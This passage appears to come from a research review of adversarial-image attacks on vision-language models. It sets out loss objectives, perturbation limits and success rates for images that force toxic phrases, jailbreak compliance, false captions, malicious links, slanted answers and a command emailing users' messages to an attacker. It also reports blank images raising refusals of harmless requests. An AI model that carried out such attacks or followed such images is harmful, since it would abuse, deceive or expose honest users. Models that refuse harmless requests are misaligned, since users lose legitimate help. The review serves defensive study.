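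The study also suggests where in the process the image acts. In most settings, the image came after the request. These models process input from left to right, so an image placed there cannot change the vectors computed for the request itself, and its effect must arise later. The canvas had raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmless requests by 36 points, and blocking all later positions from drawing on the image's tokens removed 27 of them. The researchers also took the average change that the canvas made to this model's internal vector just before the answer and added it to requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, while a random change of the same size did not raise them. The image therefore acts at least partly where the answer begins, which is also where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect.

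*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request and not on the image. The blank-image study calls this incorrect. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues used 472 harmful requests that models reliably refuse in text. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of them without an image, which left little room for an increase, and 98.5% with a blank one. In the blank-image study, the same model's refusal rate for harmful requests also barely moved, from 96.9% to 98.5%, but its refusal rate for harmless ones rose from 50.3% to 77.6%.

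Still, "primarily" seems right. In all 22 settings, the difference in refusals between harmful and harmless text-only requests is larger than any change the canvas made to either. The text mostly determines whether a model refuses in clear cases, but the image changes the outcome in many borderline ones. An honest user's question about where a landmark is would be far from borderline, and the blank-image study did not test requests as clearly harmless as that.

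Li and colleagues also tested a case closer to that of honest users, in which a harmful picture was attached to an unrelated, harmless question. Nine of ten models refused less than 26% of the time. In eight of the ten, harmful words written into the picture led to more refusals than harmful scenes did, presumably because the models read the words as text. A search for neurons involved in refusal also suggested that the models respond more to harmful text than to harmful pictures. Suppressing an average of 88 neurons per model, out of about a million candidates, cut refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons, and suppressing those had no consistent effect on new requests.

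Images matter more when the question directs the model to them. When asked to list the steps of the activity shown in a harmful picture, the models refused between 10% and 93% of the time. However, a photograph manipulated by a third party looks harmless.

### Safety training with pictures

The obvious response is to include pictures in the safety training. In 2024, Zong and colleagues published VLGuard, the first public dataset for this purpose. It has about 3,000 instructions and answers for 2,000 training images, some of them harmful but none manipulated in this report's sense. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 87.5% of harmful instructions about safe pictures before it was fine-tuned on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, and 0.9% afterwards. The same procedure with text-only safety data stopped the model from complying with plain harmful text requests, but it still answered 85.1% of the harmful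 instructions about safe pictures.

Lee and colleagues found the same contrast with preference training. Training on ratings of text alone lowered the rate of harmful replies on image tests only from 95.4% to 90.8%, while training on ratings of replies to pictures and text together lowered it to 14.0%. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models and concluded that safety training on text still does not automatically extend to harmful intent conveyed in pictures.

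*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that the fall from 87.5% to 0.9% shows the model had learned to recognise harm in pictures. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on VLGuard and gave it safe instructions in three forms. It refused 17.6% of them as text alone, 32.6% with a relevant picture and 42.2% with a plain white one. The model had apparently learned, in part, to refuse when there was an image. In a harder test, the same question was safe with one picture and dangerous with another. The model handled 64% of the safe cases and 62% of the dangerous ones correctly. This is consistent with a strong general leaning toward refusal, in which it refused a little over a third of the safe cases.

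Ding and colleagues blamed the example answers, most of which began with an apology. When they replaced these with answers that explain what is unsafe about the input, the model got 91% of the safe cases right but only 23% of the dangerous ones. They then built 4,000 training examples, each with two pictures, an instruction with dangerous intent, and an answer that reasons about the pictures before responding safely. Training on these made another model, InternVL2.5-8B, safer on several tests and slightly improved its general ability. This is an advance on VLGuard, but it teaches the model to reason about what the pictures show, and if a manipulation has made the model misidentify a picture, even sound reasoning will start from the wrong object.

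The blank-image study tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B released by Zong and colleagues, one trained on cleaned data without VLGuard and the other with VLGuard mixed in. Adding a blank canvas lowered refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% in the version without VLGuard, but raised them from 87.2% to 95.4% in the version with it. The canvas also raised the VLGuard version's refusals of harmless requests, from 56.8% to 71.9%. The safety data seems to have reversed the effect of the blank image in this pair, but one pair is not enough to explain why images make some models stricter and others looser.

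Premise 1 therefore needs a small correction. Developers can extend refusal to pictures by training on pictures, sometimes with surprisingly little data, and the refusals can generalise to kinds of harm missing from that data. Zong and colleagues removed all examples about privacy from their training data, and the model still learned to refuse harmful pictures of that kind. But these methods only extend refusal to more kinds of visible harm. They still train for average performance on unaltered images, and they don't train the model to refuse an honest user's request with a harmless-looking photograph.

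### Separating the image from the manipulation

Text-only tests can miss failures that appear only with images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 on racist answers about photographs of faces, then asked it ordinary, unrelated questions. Its answers had an average harmfulness score of 71 out of 100 for questions with pictures and 41 for questions in text. But the two tests used different questions, and all the harmful training data included pictures, so the 30-point gap does not measure the effect of adding an image to a given question.

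Tests of manipulated images face the same difficulty. Someone who shows a model a manipulated image and gets more harmful output than in text alone has measured two effects at once. With R for the rate of harmful output, the gap splits as follows:

R(manipulated) − R(text) = [R(clean) − R(text)] + [R(manipulated) − R(clean)]

The first bracket is the effect of having an image at all, and the second is the effect of the manipulation. Separating them requires a third measurement, in which the model gets the same question with a clean image (the original photograph) at the same size and in the same place in the prompt.

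Leaving out the comparison with an ordinary photograph can produce large errors. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of harmful requests in text and to 61.5% with an ordinary photograph. If a manipulated photograph raised the rate to 75%, a comparison with text would suggest that the manipulation had added about 73 percentage points, when it had added only 13.5. In a model that is stricter with images, the same omission can hide an attack's effect. If the rate were 10% in text, 3% with an ordinary photograph and 10% with a manipulated one, a comparison with text would show no effect, although the manipulation had more than tripled the rate.

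The blank-image study recommends a blank canvas as the baseline for any attack that adds an image to a request. That suits a jailbreak, where the user can choose whether to attach an image. An honest user already has a picture to ask about, so the original photograph is the better baseline. It is also safer, because a blank canvas does not always affect a model the way a photograph does. For Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, the canvas shifted the refusal threshold by 0.64, but a set of twenty everyday photographs shifted it by only 0.12.

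Another control is to add random noise to the clean photograph, with the same limit ε as the attack, so that the noisy copy differs from the original by a similar amount. If the model answers the noisy copy normally but answers the manipulated copy as the attacker wants, the optimisation caused the difference, rather than slight image degradation alone.

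## Toxic output from safety-trained models given manipulated images

Premise 3 is that a slightly changed image can determine what a safety-trained model outputs. Abusive text is a hard test of this because developers train models directly not to produce it. If pixels alone can make a model insult someone who asked an ordinary question, training never properly taught the model to withhold insults, however reliably it refuses requests for them.

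The best-known experiments date from 2023 and tested LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaMA Adapter, small open models that joined a vision encoder to a language model. These models are now outdated, but the experiments are still worth studying because they show the mechanism clearly and because later work has mostly tested other things.

### Forcing the first words

Carlini and colleagues attacked only the beginning of the reply. Let q be a conversation that ends with the user's message, t a short toxic phrase and x′ the image. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

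−log p(t | q, x′)

and leaves the rest of the reply to the model. The researchers took ordinary conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection, cut them off after a random number of turns, and took the toxic phrases from an existing list.

Every search succeeded on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, one with instruction tuning only and one with reinforcement learning from human ratings. The researchers measured how far each image had moved from its starting point as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The average was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the other averages are only three to five times larger. The two MiniGPT-4 averages are very close, and the distances for each version varied a lot from image to image, so there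 is no sign that training on human ratings made the manipulated images less effective.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.86 spread evenly is a tiny change, a little over half a brightness step per value. But the searches started from random noise, so the result was still coloured static. A photograph of a horse gives the model something definite to describe, so an attacker may have to change it more to make an insult more likely than a description.

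The measure of success was also crude, because a reply counted as toxic if it contained the chosen words anywhere. In the researchers' parallel experiments with text, Vicuna once swore at the user and then explained that it was joking, which counted as a success. A 100% success rate therefore means that the attacker could always get the chosen words, not that every reply was abusive throughout, although the models usually continued the way they started.

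By contrast, the better of the two text searches described earlier reached at most 8% on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, but 61% on LLaMA, which had no safety training, and 84% on GPT-2. By these figures alone, safety training appears to have worked.

But in the brute-force check on GPT-2, these searches missed most of the solutions known to exist, at least when the goal was a next token with a frequency of about one in a million. Much of the gap between 8% and 100% may therefore come from differences in how well the searches work. So the 8% is poor evidence that Vicuna had learned to withhold toxic text.

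### One image and 66 insults

Carlini and colleagues built a new image for each phrase and conversation. A third party would prefer one image that works with many questions. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, came closer to that, although they were studying jailbreaks. (The first author later led the study that found safety training to be only a few tokens deep.) They collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general, and searched for the image that minimises

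Σ −log p(yᵢ | x′), summed over the 66 sentences yᵢ

The formula contains no question from the user. The researchers compare the method to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input instead of its weights. On this view, the image works like brief fine-tuning on insults, and its effect should extend beyond the 66 sentences.

It did. The researchers paired the image with each of 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies per instruction from MiniGPT-4, and checked by hand whether the model had complied. Three versions of the image started from a photograph of a panda and changed it only within a limit ε. A fourth started from noise and had no limit. For comparison, they optimised a string of 32 text tokens for the same purpose. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model complied.

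| Input added to the instruction | Attacks on a group | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Manipulated, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Manipulated, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Manipulated, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Manipulated, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
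| Optimised text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

None of the 66 sentences explains how to commit a crime, yet the image raised compliance with violent and criminal instructions from about 50% to 80% or more. As the first row shows, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of those instructions when given an untouched picture of a panda, so its protection was weak even before the attack. Every percentage in the last column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests only three instructions with ten replies each, so the drop from 73.3% to 53.3% when ε doubles is probably noise.

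The effect was smaller with a larger and more varied set of prompts. Qi and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts from an existing collection of attempts to provoke harmful replies and had OpenAI's moderation tool judge the replies. It flagged 9.4% of replies with the clean photograph and between 20.7% and 24.7% with the manipulated images. The researchers warn that such tools miss many harmful replies, so these figures may be too low.

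The main result seems to be repeatable. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) compares the results of a gradient-free search with those in this table. At ε = 16/255, the search matched the earlier compliance rates for violence and hostility to humanity, came within about a point on disinformation, and fell 11.5 points short on attacks on a group.

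### Does more safety training help?

Qi and colleagues also compared models with different amounts of safety training. MiniGPT-4 contains Vicuna, which learned some of ChatGPT's refusals by imitation when its developers fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations. The researchers also built a version of LLaVA around LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with example answers and repeated rounds of human ratings. They considered LLaMA-2-Chat the most thoroughly safety-trained open language model of the time. They kept its weights frozen when they added vision, which prevented the erosion of refusals that fine-tuning usually causes.

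The test used the 1,225 unfinished sentences in the RealToxicityPrompts collection that were most likely to draw toxic continuations. A reply counted as toxic if Google's Perspective classifier scored it above 0.5 on at least one of six attributes, such as profanity or threat.

| | MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | LLaVA (LLaMA-2-Chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 34.8% | 9.2% |
| Manipulated, ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 30.3% |
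| Strongest manipulated image | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Rise from clean to strongest, in points | 32.4 | 43.1 |
| Ratio of strongest to clean | 1.9 | 5.7 |

LLaVA, which has the better safety training, produces toxic output less often than MiniGPT-4 when both are given manipulated images, but its rate rises more. The strongest image for MiniGPT-4 had a pixel-change limit of 64/255 and the one for LLaVA a limit of 32/255, so the comparison at 16/255 is fairer. At that limit, MiniGPT-4's rate rises by 18.8 points, to 1.5 times its original level, and LLaVA's rises by 21.1 points, to 3.3 times its original level. A second classifier, Detoxify, gives lower rates, but LLaVA's still rises more, by 19.2 points compared with 17.3 for MiniGPT-4.

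LLaVA's rate does rise more, but this comparison is a little unfair to LLaMA-2-Chat, because a model that starts at 9.2% has more room to rise than one that starts at 34.8%. The models can also be compared by the net share of previously clean replies that became toxic. For the strongest images, that share is about 50% (32.4 / 65.2) for MiniGPT-4 and about 47% (43.1 / 90.8) for LLaVA. At 16/255, the shares are 29% and 23%. By this measure the two models are nearly equal, with a slight advantage for the one with more safety training. The heavier training lowered the starting rate a great deal but seems to have added only a little resistance to the image.

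The ratio is the alarming figure for developers, because the better a model does on ordinary pictures, the less that result indicates about manipulated ones. A developer who tested this LLaVA on ordinary pictures and found 9.2% toxic continuations would have underestimated the rate under attack almost sixfold. For MiniGPT-4, the underestimate would have been twofold.

Comparing two models isn't enough to show what safety training does in general. These two also differ in their vision encoders and in how the encoder connects to the language model, and either difference could make a manipulated image more or less effective. A fair test would attack one model at several stages of safety training, with the same effort at each stage. The MiniGPT-4 pair in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues comes closer to this, and it also showed no clear benefit from safety training.

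The heavier training did seem to help against images built for a different model. Images made for InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's rate of toxic continuations to at most 20.6%, and many had no effect. Images made for MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's rate from 34.2% to between 50.7% and 57.5%, but those two models both use Vicuna and have similar encoders. Qi and colleagues considered attacks on commercial models using images made for other models a practical risk, but they tested only open models. They also found that cleaning the image with a diffusion model before use removed much of the effect.

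The optimised text is a useful check on the 8% that Carlini and colleagues found. It raised MiniGPT-4's toxic continuations from 34.8% to 54.8%, slightly more than the image at 16/255 did, although the search took about 12 times as much computation. Text searches of 2023 could make a model generally more toxic when the prompt already invited toxicity. They mostly failed at the harder task of getting one particular phrase in an ordinary conversation, which the images did every time.

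### Starting abuse or continuing it

The sentences in RealToxicityPrompts were chosen to provoke toxic output, unlike an honest user's question. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* that this difference matters a great deal, because images like those of Qi and colleagues mostly help a model continue text that is already toxic and do little to make it start producing toxic text.

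The argument begins with the objective. For a toxic sentence with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the loss is the sum

Σ −log p(cₖ | c₁ … cₖ₋₁, x′), over all positions k

In nearly all of these terms, toxic words already precede the word that the search is meant to make more likely. Kim and colleagues suspected that a model would often continue such a beginning harmfully even without a manipulated image. To test this, they gave LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP a clean picture and the beginnings of sentences, sorted by how toxic they were. The share of harmful continuations rose from almost none for the least toxic beginnings to about 20% for the most toxic.

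The objection is partly right. The older objective does reward an image for starting an insult, because the first term of the sum has no toxic text before it. But each sentence has only one such term, and the search can lower the total a good deal by improving the others. The objection is much weaker against Carlini and colleagues, who optimised only a short phrase at the start of the reply, after an ordinary conversation.

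Kim and colleagues propose an objective in which the preceding text is always harmless. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be the tokens of a harmless sentence, and tₖ a toxic token to put in position k. The new loss is

Σ −log p(tₖ | b₁ … bₖ₋₁, x′), over all positions k

After "Humans need", for example, the search makes an insult more likely where "clean air" would normally follow. Because nothing in the text suggests abuse, the image alone has to cause it. The researchers used this loss for a minority of the search steps and the older loss for the rest, so that the model would both start an insult and continue it. They capped the image changes at ε = 32/255.

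They compared the two kinds of image on RealToxicityPrompts and on four collections of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that Perspective rated toxic. "Older" is an image optimised on Qi and colleagues' 66 sentences, and "new" is an image optimised for both objectives.

| Test prompts | InstructBLIP: clean | older | new | LLaVA-1.5: clean | older | new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
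| AdvBench | 1.2 | 4.8 | 43.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| HarmBench | 2.3 | 7.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 16.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.3 | 7.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 2.6 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 29.4 | 51.6 | 75.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 64.2 |

The older image raised toxic language by about 20 points on RealToxicityPrompts, where 71% of the prompts are openly toxic, and by five points or less on the other prompt sets, where at most 4% are. This fits the objection well. The comparison also seems reasonably fair to the older method, since Kim and colleagues' version of it produced a rise of 22 points for InstructBLIP, close to the 26 points Qi and colleagues had reported at the same ε.

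The new image did much better when the text contained no abuse, but on LLaVA-1.5 it had almost no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts. This is also consistent with the image being mainly good at starting the abuse.

The toxic-language figures are the study's most relevant results for honest users, even though every request behind them was harmful or provocative. AdvBench consists mostly of requests for forbidden help, such as instructions for building a bomb. An answer to such a request is dangerous but need not be rude, and only 1.2% of InstructBLIP's replies contained toxic language with a clean picture, compared with 43.5% with the new image. The requests did not call for most of this abuse, so it probably came from the image, which might well produce it after an innocent question too. InstructBLIP's replies also grew more obscene and less coherent as the researchers gave the new objective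 more weight, which also suggests that the abuse had little to do with the question.

The new image also weakened refusals, though less so for InstructBLIP. Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, classified 62.1% of InstructBLIP's replies to AdvBench as unsafe with a clean picture and 83.6% with the new image. InstructBLIP had little safety training to overcome, since most of its replies were already unsafe with a clean picture. LLaVA-1.5 is the better example, as its share of unsafe replies rose from 16.9% to 58.6%.

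Still, the "benign" in the title refers to the text used while building the image. All five test sets contain harmful requests or sentences meant to provoke. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one, but Kim and colleagues used only the harmful half. They could easily have tested whether an innocent user gets abuse by running the harmless half with the same images.

Compression matters more to a third party than to a jailbreaker, who can give the model the exact file, because websites often recompress the pictures that people upload. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEG files at quality 90, Detoxify found toxic language in 6.0% of InstructBLIP's replies to AdvBench, down from 44.3%, and in none of LLaVA-1.5's, down from 12.7%. They describe their attack as robust to compression, and by Llama Guard's count it partly is, since 34.8% of LLaVA-1.5's replies were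 still unsafe, twice the rate with clean images. But that count mostly reflects compliance with harmful requests, which an honest user doesn't make, and the unprompted abuse almost disappeared. An attacker who expected compression could try to allow for it during the search, so compression makes the attack harder but isn't a dependable safeguard.

### What researchers have tested since

Researchers have not tested newer models as closely for abusive output. The 2026 study of black-box optimisation still attacked older models, again with harmful requests. It used InstructBLIP (83% success on AdvBench), LLaVA (73%) and MiniGPT-4 (60%).

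The most useful later experiment is by Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*. They attacked Phi-3.5-Vision, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2-VL-2B, and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B for comparison. Their objective has no toxic text in it at all. For a set of questions q, they look for the image that minimises

Σ −log p("Sure, here it is" | q, x′), summed over the questions

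An image that makes the model start its reply by agreeing should get it past the opening words, where a refusal would appear. A stronger version picks the target at random from a list of agreeable openings, which keeps the model from getting stuck on one phrase.

When the models received harmful requests from the SafeBench collection as text alone, Llama Guard classified between 1.9% and 18.5% of their replies as unsafe, depending on the model. With the stronger version of the image, the share rose to 65.0% for Llama, 72.9% for Qwen, 87.3% for LLaVA and 93.4% for Phi. So models from 2024 still failed, including Phi, which had been among the most reliable at refusing the text-only requests.

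It is less clear how much of this is due to the manipulation, because the starting figures come from requests with no image, and an ordinary photograph alone can make LLaVA-1.5-7B far less safe. The mere presence of an image is unlikely to explain the result for Phi, since the simpler version of the attack also used an image and reached only 20.5%. For LLaVA, we can't tell without a clean photograph as a control.

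The changes were also large. Rahmatullaev and colleagues give a range for the limit that corresponds to roughly 26/255 to 128/255, which a user would probably notice. They also found that saving the image in whole brightness steps could break the attack, so they added random noise during the search to make it more robust. This kind of attack is of little use against an honest user anyway, because about two-thirds of the questions used to build the image were harmless, and "Sure, here it is" is an acceptable answer to those.

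Liu and Lao did test innocent questions on newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But none of their seven target phrases was abusive. The phrases included a web address, a false claim about an election and an advertisement for a discount. So their results don't show whether such a model would withhold an insult under a direct attack.

### The honest user's cell

The studies can be sorted by whether the request was innocent and whether the image was manipulated. The upper right cell covers honest users with manipulated images.

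| | Clean image | Manipulated image |
|---|---|---|
| **Innocent request** | Carlini and colleagues: harmless replies, without a rate. Kim and colleagues: almost no harmful continuations of harmless text. Liu and Lao: normal answers, as a baseline. | Carlini and colleagues: the chosen toxic phrase in 100% of cases, on four models of 2023, with images made from noise. Liu and Lao: newer models, but no toxic targets. |
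| **Harmful request or provocative text** | Qi and colleagues: 20–50% compliance, 9–35% toxic continuations. Kim and colleagues: 0–45% toxic replies. | Qi and colleagues: 50–91% compliance, 52–67% toxic continuations with the strongest images. Kim and colleagues: 12–75% toxic replies with the new image. Rahmatullaev and colleagues: 65–93% unsafe replies. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*: 60–83% success. |

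Only one study tested whether a manipulated image can make a safety-trained model abuse an honest user. Every search for such an image succeeded, which is enough to refute the idea that safety training of the kind used in 2023 removes a model's ability to abuse an innocent user. The study does not show that a third party could do this with a photograph that looks normal, though other studies supply parts of that case. Qi and colleagues started from a photograph and changed each pixel by at most 16/255, but they used provocative text. Kim and colleagues got abuse that the request had not asked for, but they used harmful requests and a limit of 32/255. Schlarmann and Hein used photographs, innocent questions and a limit of 4/255, but their target sentences were false captions, which safety training does not teach a model to avoid.

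The parts can probably be combined, because the search is the same in each case and only the target and the limit differ. Researchers could settle this by manipulating ordinary photographs against a recent open model, with pixel changes limited to 4/255 or 8/255, and pairing them with everyday questions. They would save the original, a copy with random noise and the manipulated version the way a website would, then compare the rate of abusive replies for each.

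## False answers, slanted answers and tool calls that no refusal rule forbids

Premise 4 is that much harmful text is not of a kind that models learn to withhold. "Please reset your password" is useful advice on a company's help page, and a model that summarises the page should repeat it. If a model gives the same sentence as a caption for a photograph of horses, it could be the first step of a fraud. A rule based only on the text must allow both or forbid both.

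Under a better rule, a filter would also check whether the answer fits the request. It could then block an instruction about passwords when the user asked for a caption, without any information about the picture. But this rule fails for "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination", the other sentence that Schlarmann and Hein tried to force a model to produce, because that caption is true of some photographs and false of others. To enforce a developer's ban on false claims about vaccines here, the filter would need information about what the original photograph showed. If the filter is itself a model that receives the manipulated image, it may make the same mistake.

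Ordinary training discourages false captions without a refusal rule. Under the reward r = h · s that OpenAI used for GPT-5, a caption about passwords for a picture of horses would receive almost no reward, because its helpfulness h would be close to 0. But the reward affects only answers that come up during training, and the model almost never produces such a caption for an ordinary picture of horses. No refusal rule forbids these answers, so refusal training doesn't target them, and training for accuracy makes them rare only on average.

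### Dictating a caption

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo by minimizing the usual targeted loss, −log p(y | x), where y is the attacker's chosen sentence and x includes the manipulated photograph. The formula is the same whether or not the sentence is true or harmful. Safety training makes the first few tokens of an insult less likely, so the attacker has more to overcome than with a false caption, where the only obstacle is the model's tendency to describe what the photograph shows.

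The model has to produce the whole sentence correctly, which gets harder as the sentence gets longer. If the search raises each token of a six-token sentence to a probability of 0.95, and the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the sentence appears about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). At 0.8 per token, it appears only 26% of the time. A 33-token computer command needs 0.99 per token to reach 72%. However, many systems always pick the most likely token, and they produce the sentence every time if each of its tokens has a probability above one half.

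The table gives the percentage of captions that contained the attacker's exact sentence after 500 search steps.

| Sentence | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7 | 100 |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0 | 83.8 |

Success rates at 1/255 were low partly because the researchers had to limit how long they searched. In a smaller test with 5,000 steps, success reached 83%. They also gave the model four example pictures with captions before the picture in question. When the attacker could alter the examples too, success at 1/255 rose to 86% for the password sentence and 23% for the vaccine sentence. A third party will rarely control a user's examples, and without that control the rates stayed at about 53% and 4%.

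Untargeted attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its full range cut OpenFlamingo's accuracy on general-knowledge questions about pictures from 34.7% to 1.9%. On VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about pictures, accuracy fell from 17.9% to 3.1%.

Schlarmann and Hein tested only OpenFlamingo and did not compare a safety-trained model with an untrained one, so their claim that alignment leaves honest users exposed is an inference. The inference is reasonable for these two sentences, since there is no reason for safety training to make either of them unlikely. But the experiment measured how well an image can make the model produce a chosen sentence, and its results would have been the same even if safety training made a great difference to other models. Later targeted attacks on LLaVA with and without a robust encoder test a remedy, not the effect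 of safety training.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) attacked a model with serious safety training, a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They also made the task harder in a way that matters for honest users, by requiring a single image to work with 1,000 user instructions they had not used to build it. In one test, the image had to make the model reply with a sentence that sent the user to a malicious website. In another, the reply had to be a command that emailed the user's message to the attacker. In a third, the model had to answer 20 questions as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. The table gives success rates in percent.

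| ε | Link to a malicious website | Email to the attacker | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 or 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 5 |
| 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 10 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 40 |
| No limit | 100 | 100 | 85 |

The dip from 80% to 73% in the email column must come from an imperfect search, because every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

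At 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein forced the password sentence in about half of all captions, while Bailey and colleagues never succeeded even at 2/255. The two teams used different models and searches, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Schlarmann and Hein's images had to work with only one known prompt. A third party who has to prepare for any question probably needs a larger change. At 4/255, which is still hard to notice in most photographs, Bailey and colleagues' images made the safety-trained model produce the attacker's sentence almost every time. Any effect of safety training was too small to help, though Bailey and colleagues didn't test whether there was one by attacking a version without safety training.

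The last column is more encouraging because it shows that implanting a false belief is much harder than forcing a fixed sentence. A fixed sentence is the easiest output to force, but also the least believable, since it ignores the question. When the attack worked, the model answered consistently as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, naming the Tiber as the river beside it. But with changes to the image limited to 16/255, it gave answers consistent with Rome to only two of the 20 questions, compared with 17 when there was no limit.

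### Answers that fit the picture and carry a slant

A slanted answer avoids this problem because it can be relevant, fluent and even accurate in its details. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang and colleagues), which introduced the two conditions for a believable attack, gives the example of a chart of a company's share price. The hidden manipulation can make the model describe the same chart optimistically or pessimistically, or recommend a different investment.

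They attacked MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP with 15 pictures. The twelve aims were a positive, negative or neutral tone, formal or informal language, answers in English, French or Spanish, a Republican or Democratic slant, an advertisement for an investment scheme, and a link the attacker chose. The default limit on changes to a picture was ε = 32/255. For six of these aims, the table gives the percentage of answers that met the aim, first with the clean picture and then with the manipulated one.

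| Aim | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 → 44 | 13 → 41 | 11 → 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 → 33 | 3 → 5 | 26 → 18 |
| Republican slant | 0 → 45 | 0 → 18 | 0 → 27 |
| Democratic slant | 0 → 38 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 37 |
| Advertisement | 0 → 51 | 0 → 33 | 0 → 49 |
| Link | 0 → 22 | 0 → 25 | 0 → 31 |

The results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that all twelve hidden aims worked about as well as open instructions. Nearly all answers were already in English and formal before the attack, so success on those two aims shows very little, and the attempt to make InstructBLIP more negative made it less negative. The results for political slant, advertisements and links are better evidence because clean pictures never produced them. The attack produced them at rates of 15% to 51%, which is high for an attacker who doesn't know the user's question.

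Developers do care about slant, and Anthropic, for example, tests its models for political even-handedness. But refusal training gives a model little basis for rejecting slanted answers. An optimistic reading of a share price may be the right one, and a single favourable answer about a politician breaks no rule. The harm is that a stranger chose the slant, which can't be detected from the question or the answer.

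When Zhang and colleagues openly asked MiniGPT-4 to talk like a fictional character, it refused, but a manipulated image with the same aim made it do so. This is a single example with a harmless instruction, so it is weak evidence about dangerous requests. It still fits premise 1 well, because the model had learned to decline a certain kind of request and the image produced the behaviour without one.

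Manipulated images also sometimes worked better than typed instructions. When Zhang and colleagues typed an instruction to include the advertisement, MiniGPT-4 complied in 36% of its answers, LLaVA in 9% and InstructBLIP in 1%, all below the rates for the manipulated images. LLaVA answered in French 8% of the time when told to and 31% of the time when given an image designed to make it do so. The researchers suspect that training on image descriptions had suppressed abilities that the underlying language model still had. If so, a developer cannot find out what an image can make a model do by testing how the model responds to typed instructions.

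Smaller changes make the attack much weaker. With MiniGPT-4, halving ε from 32/255 to 16/255 cut positive answers from 44% to 26%, compared with 18% for clean pictures. The researchers also tried limiting the total distance between the original and altered images, which lets a few pixels change a lot if the others change little. At the tightest limit, which they expected to be less noticeable than a change of 16/255, 25% of answers were positive, only seven points above the clean rate. At the loosest, 83% were. These experiments show that an image can slant an answer, but give only weak evidence that it can do so without visible traces.

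### Would the user notice?

Adults who can see the image will probably notice the crudest attacks, such as a caption about passwords. They are much less likely to notice a slanted answer. A judge model found about 96% of the answers to Zhang and colleagues' manipulated images relevant to both the question and the picture, almost as many as for clean images. A user who already knew how to read the share-price chart would have had little reason to ask about it, so those who do ask are probably less able to spot a slant.

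In some uses, nobody compares the answer with the picture. Schlarmann and Hein mention software that writes news articles from images. A reader of such an article may never see the original photograph, and an editor who sees it may not know whether the person in the hospital bed fell ill after a vaccination.

The objection also has to deal with numbers. Let a be the share of answers that the attacker controls, d the share of users who notice something wrong, and u the share of the remaining users who act on the answer. The share of users harmed is then

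a · (1 − d) · u

Suppose a is 40%, nine in ten users notice, and a fifth of the rest act on what they read. Then 0.4 · 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.8% of users become victims, or 800 people if 100,000 ask a model about the picture.

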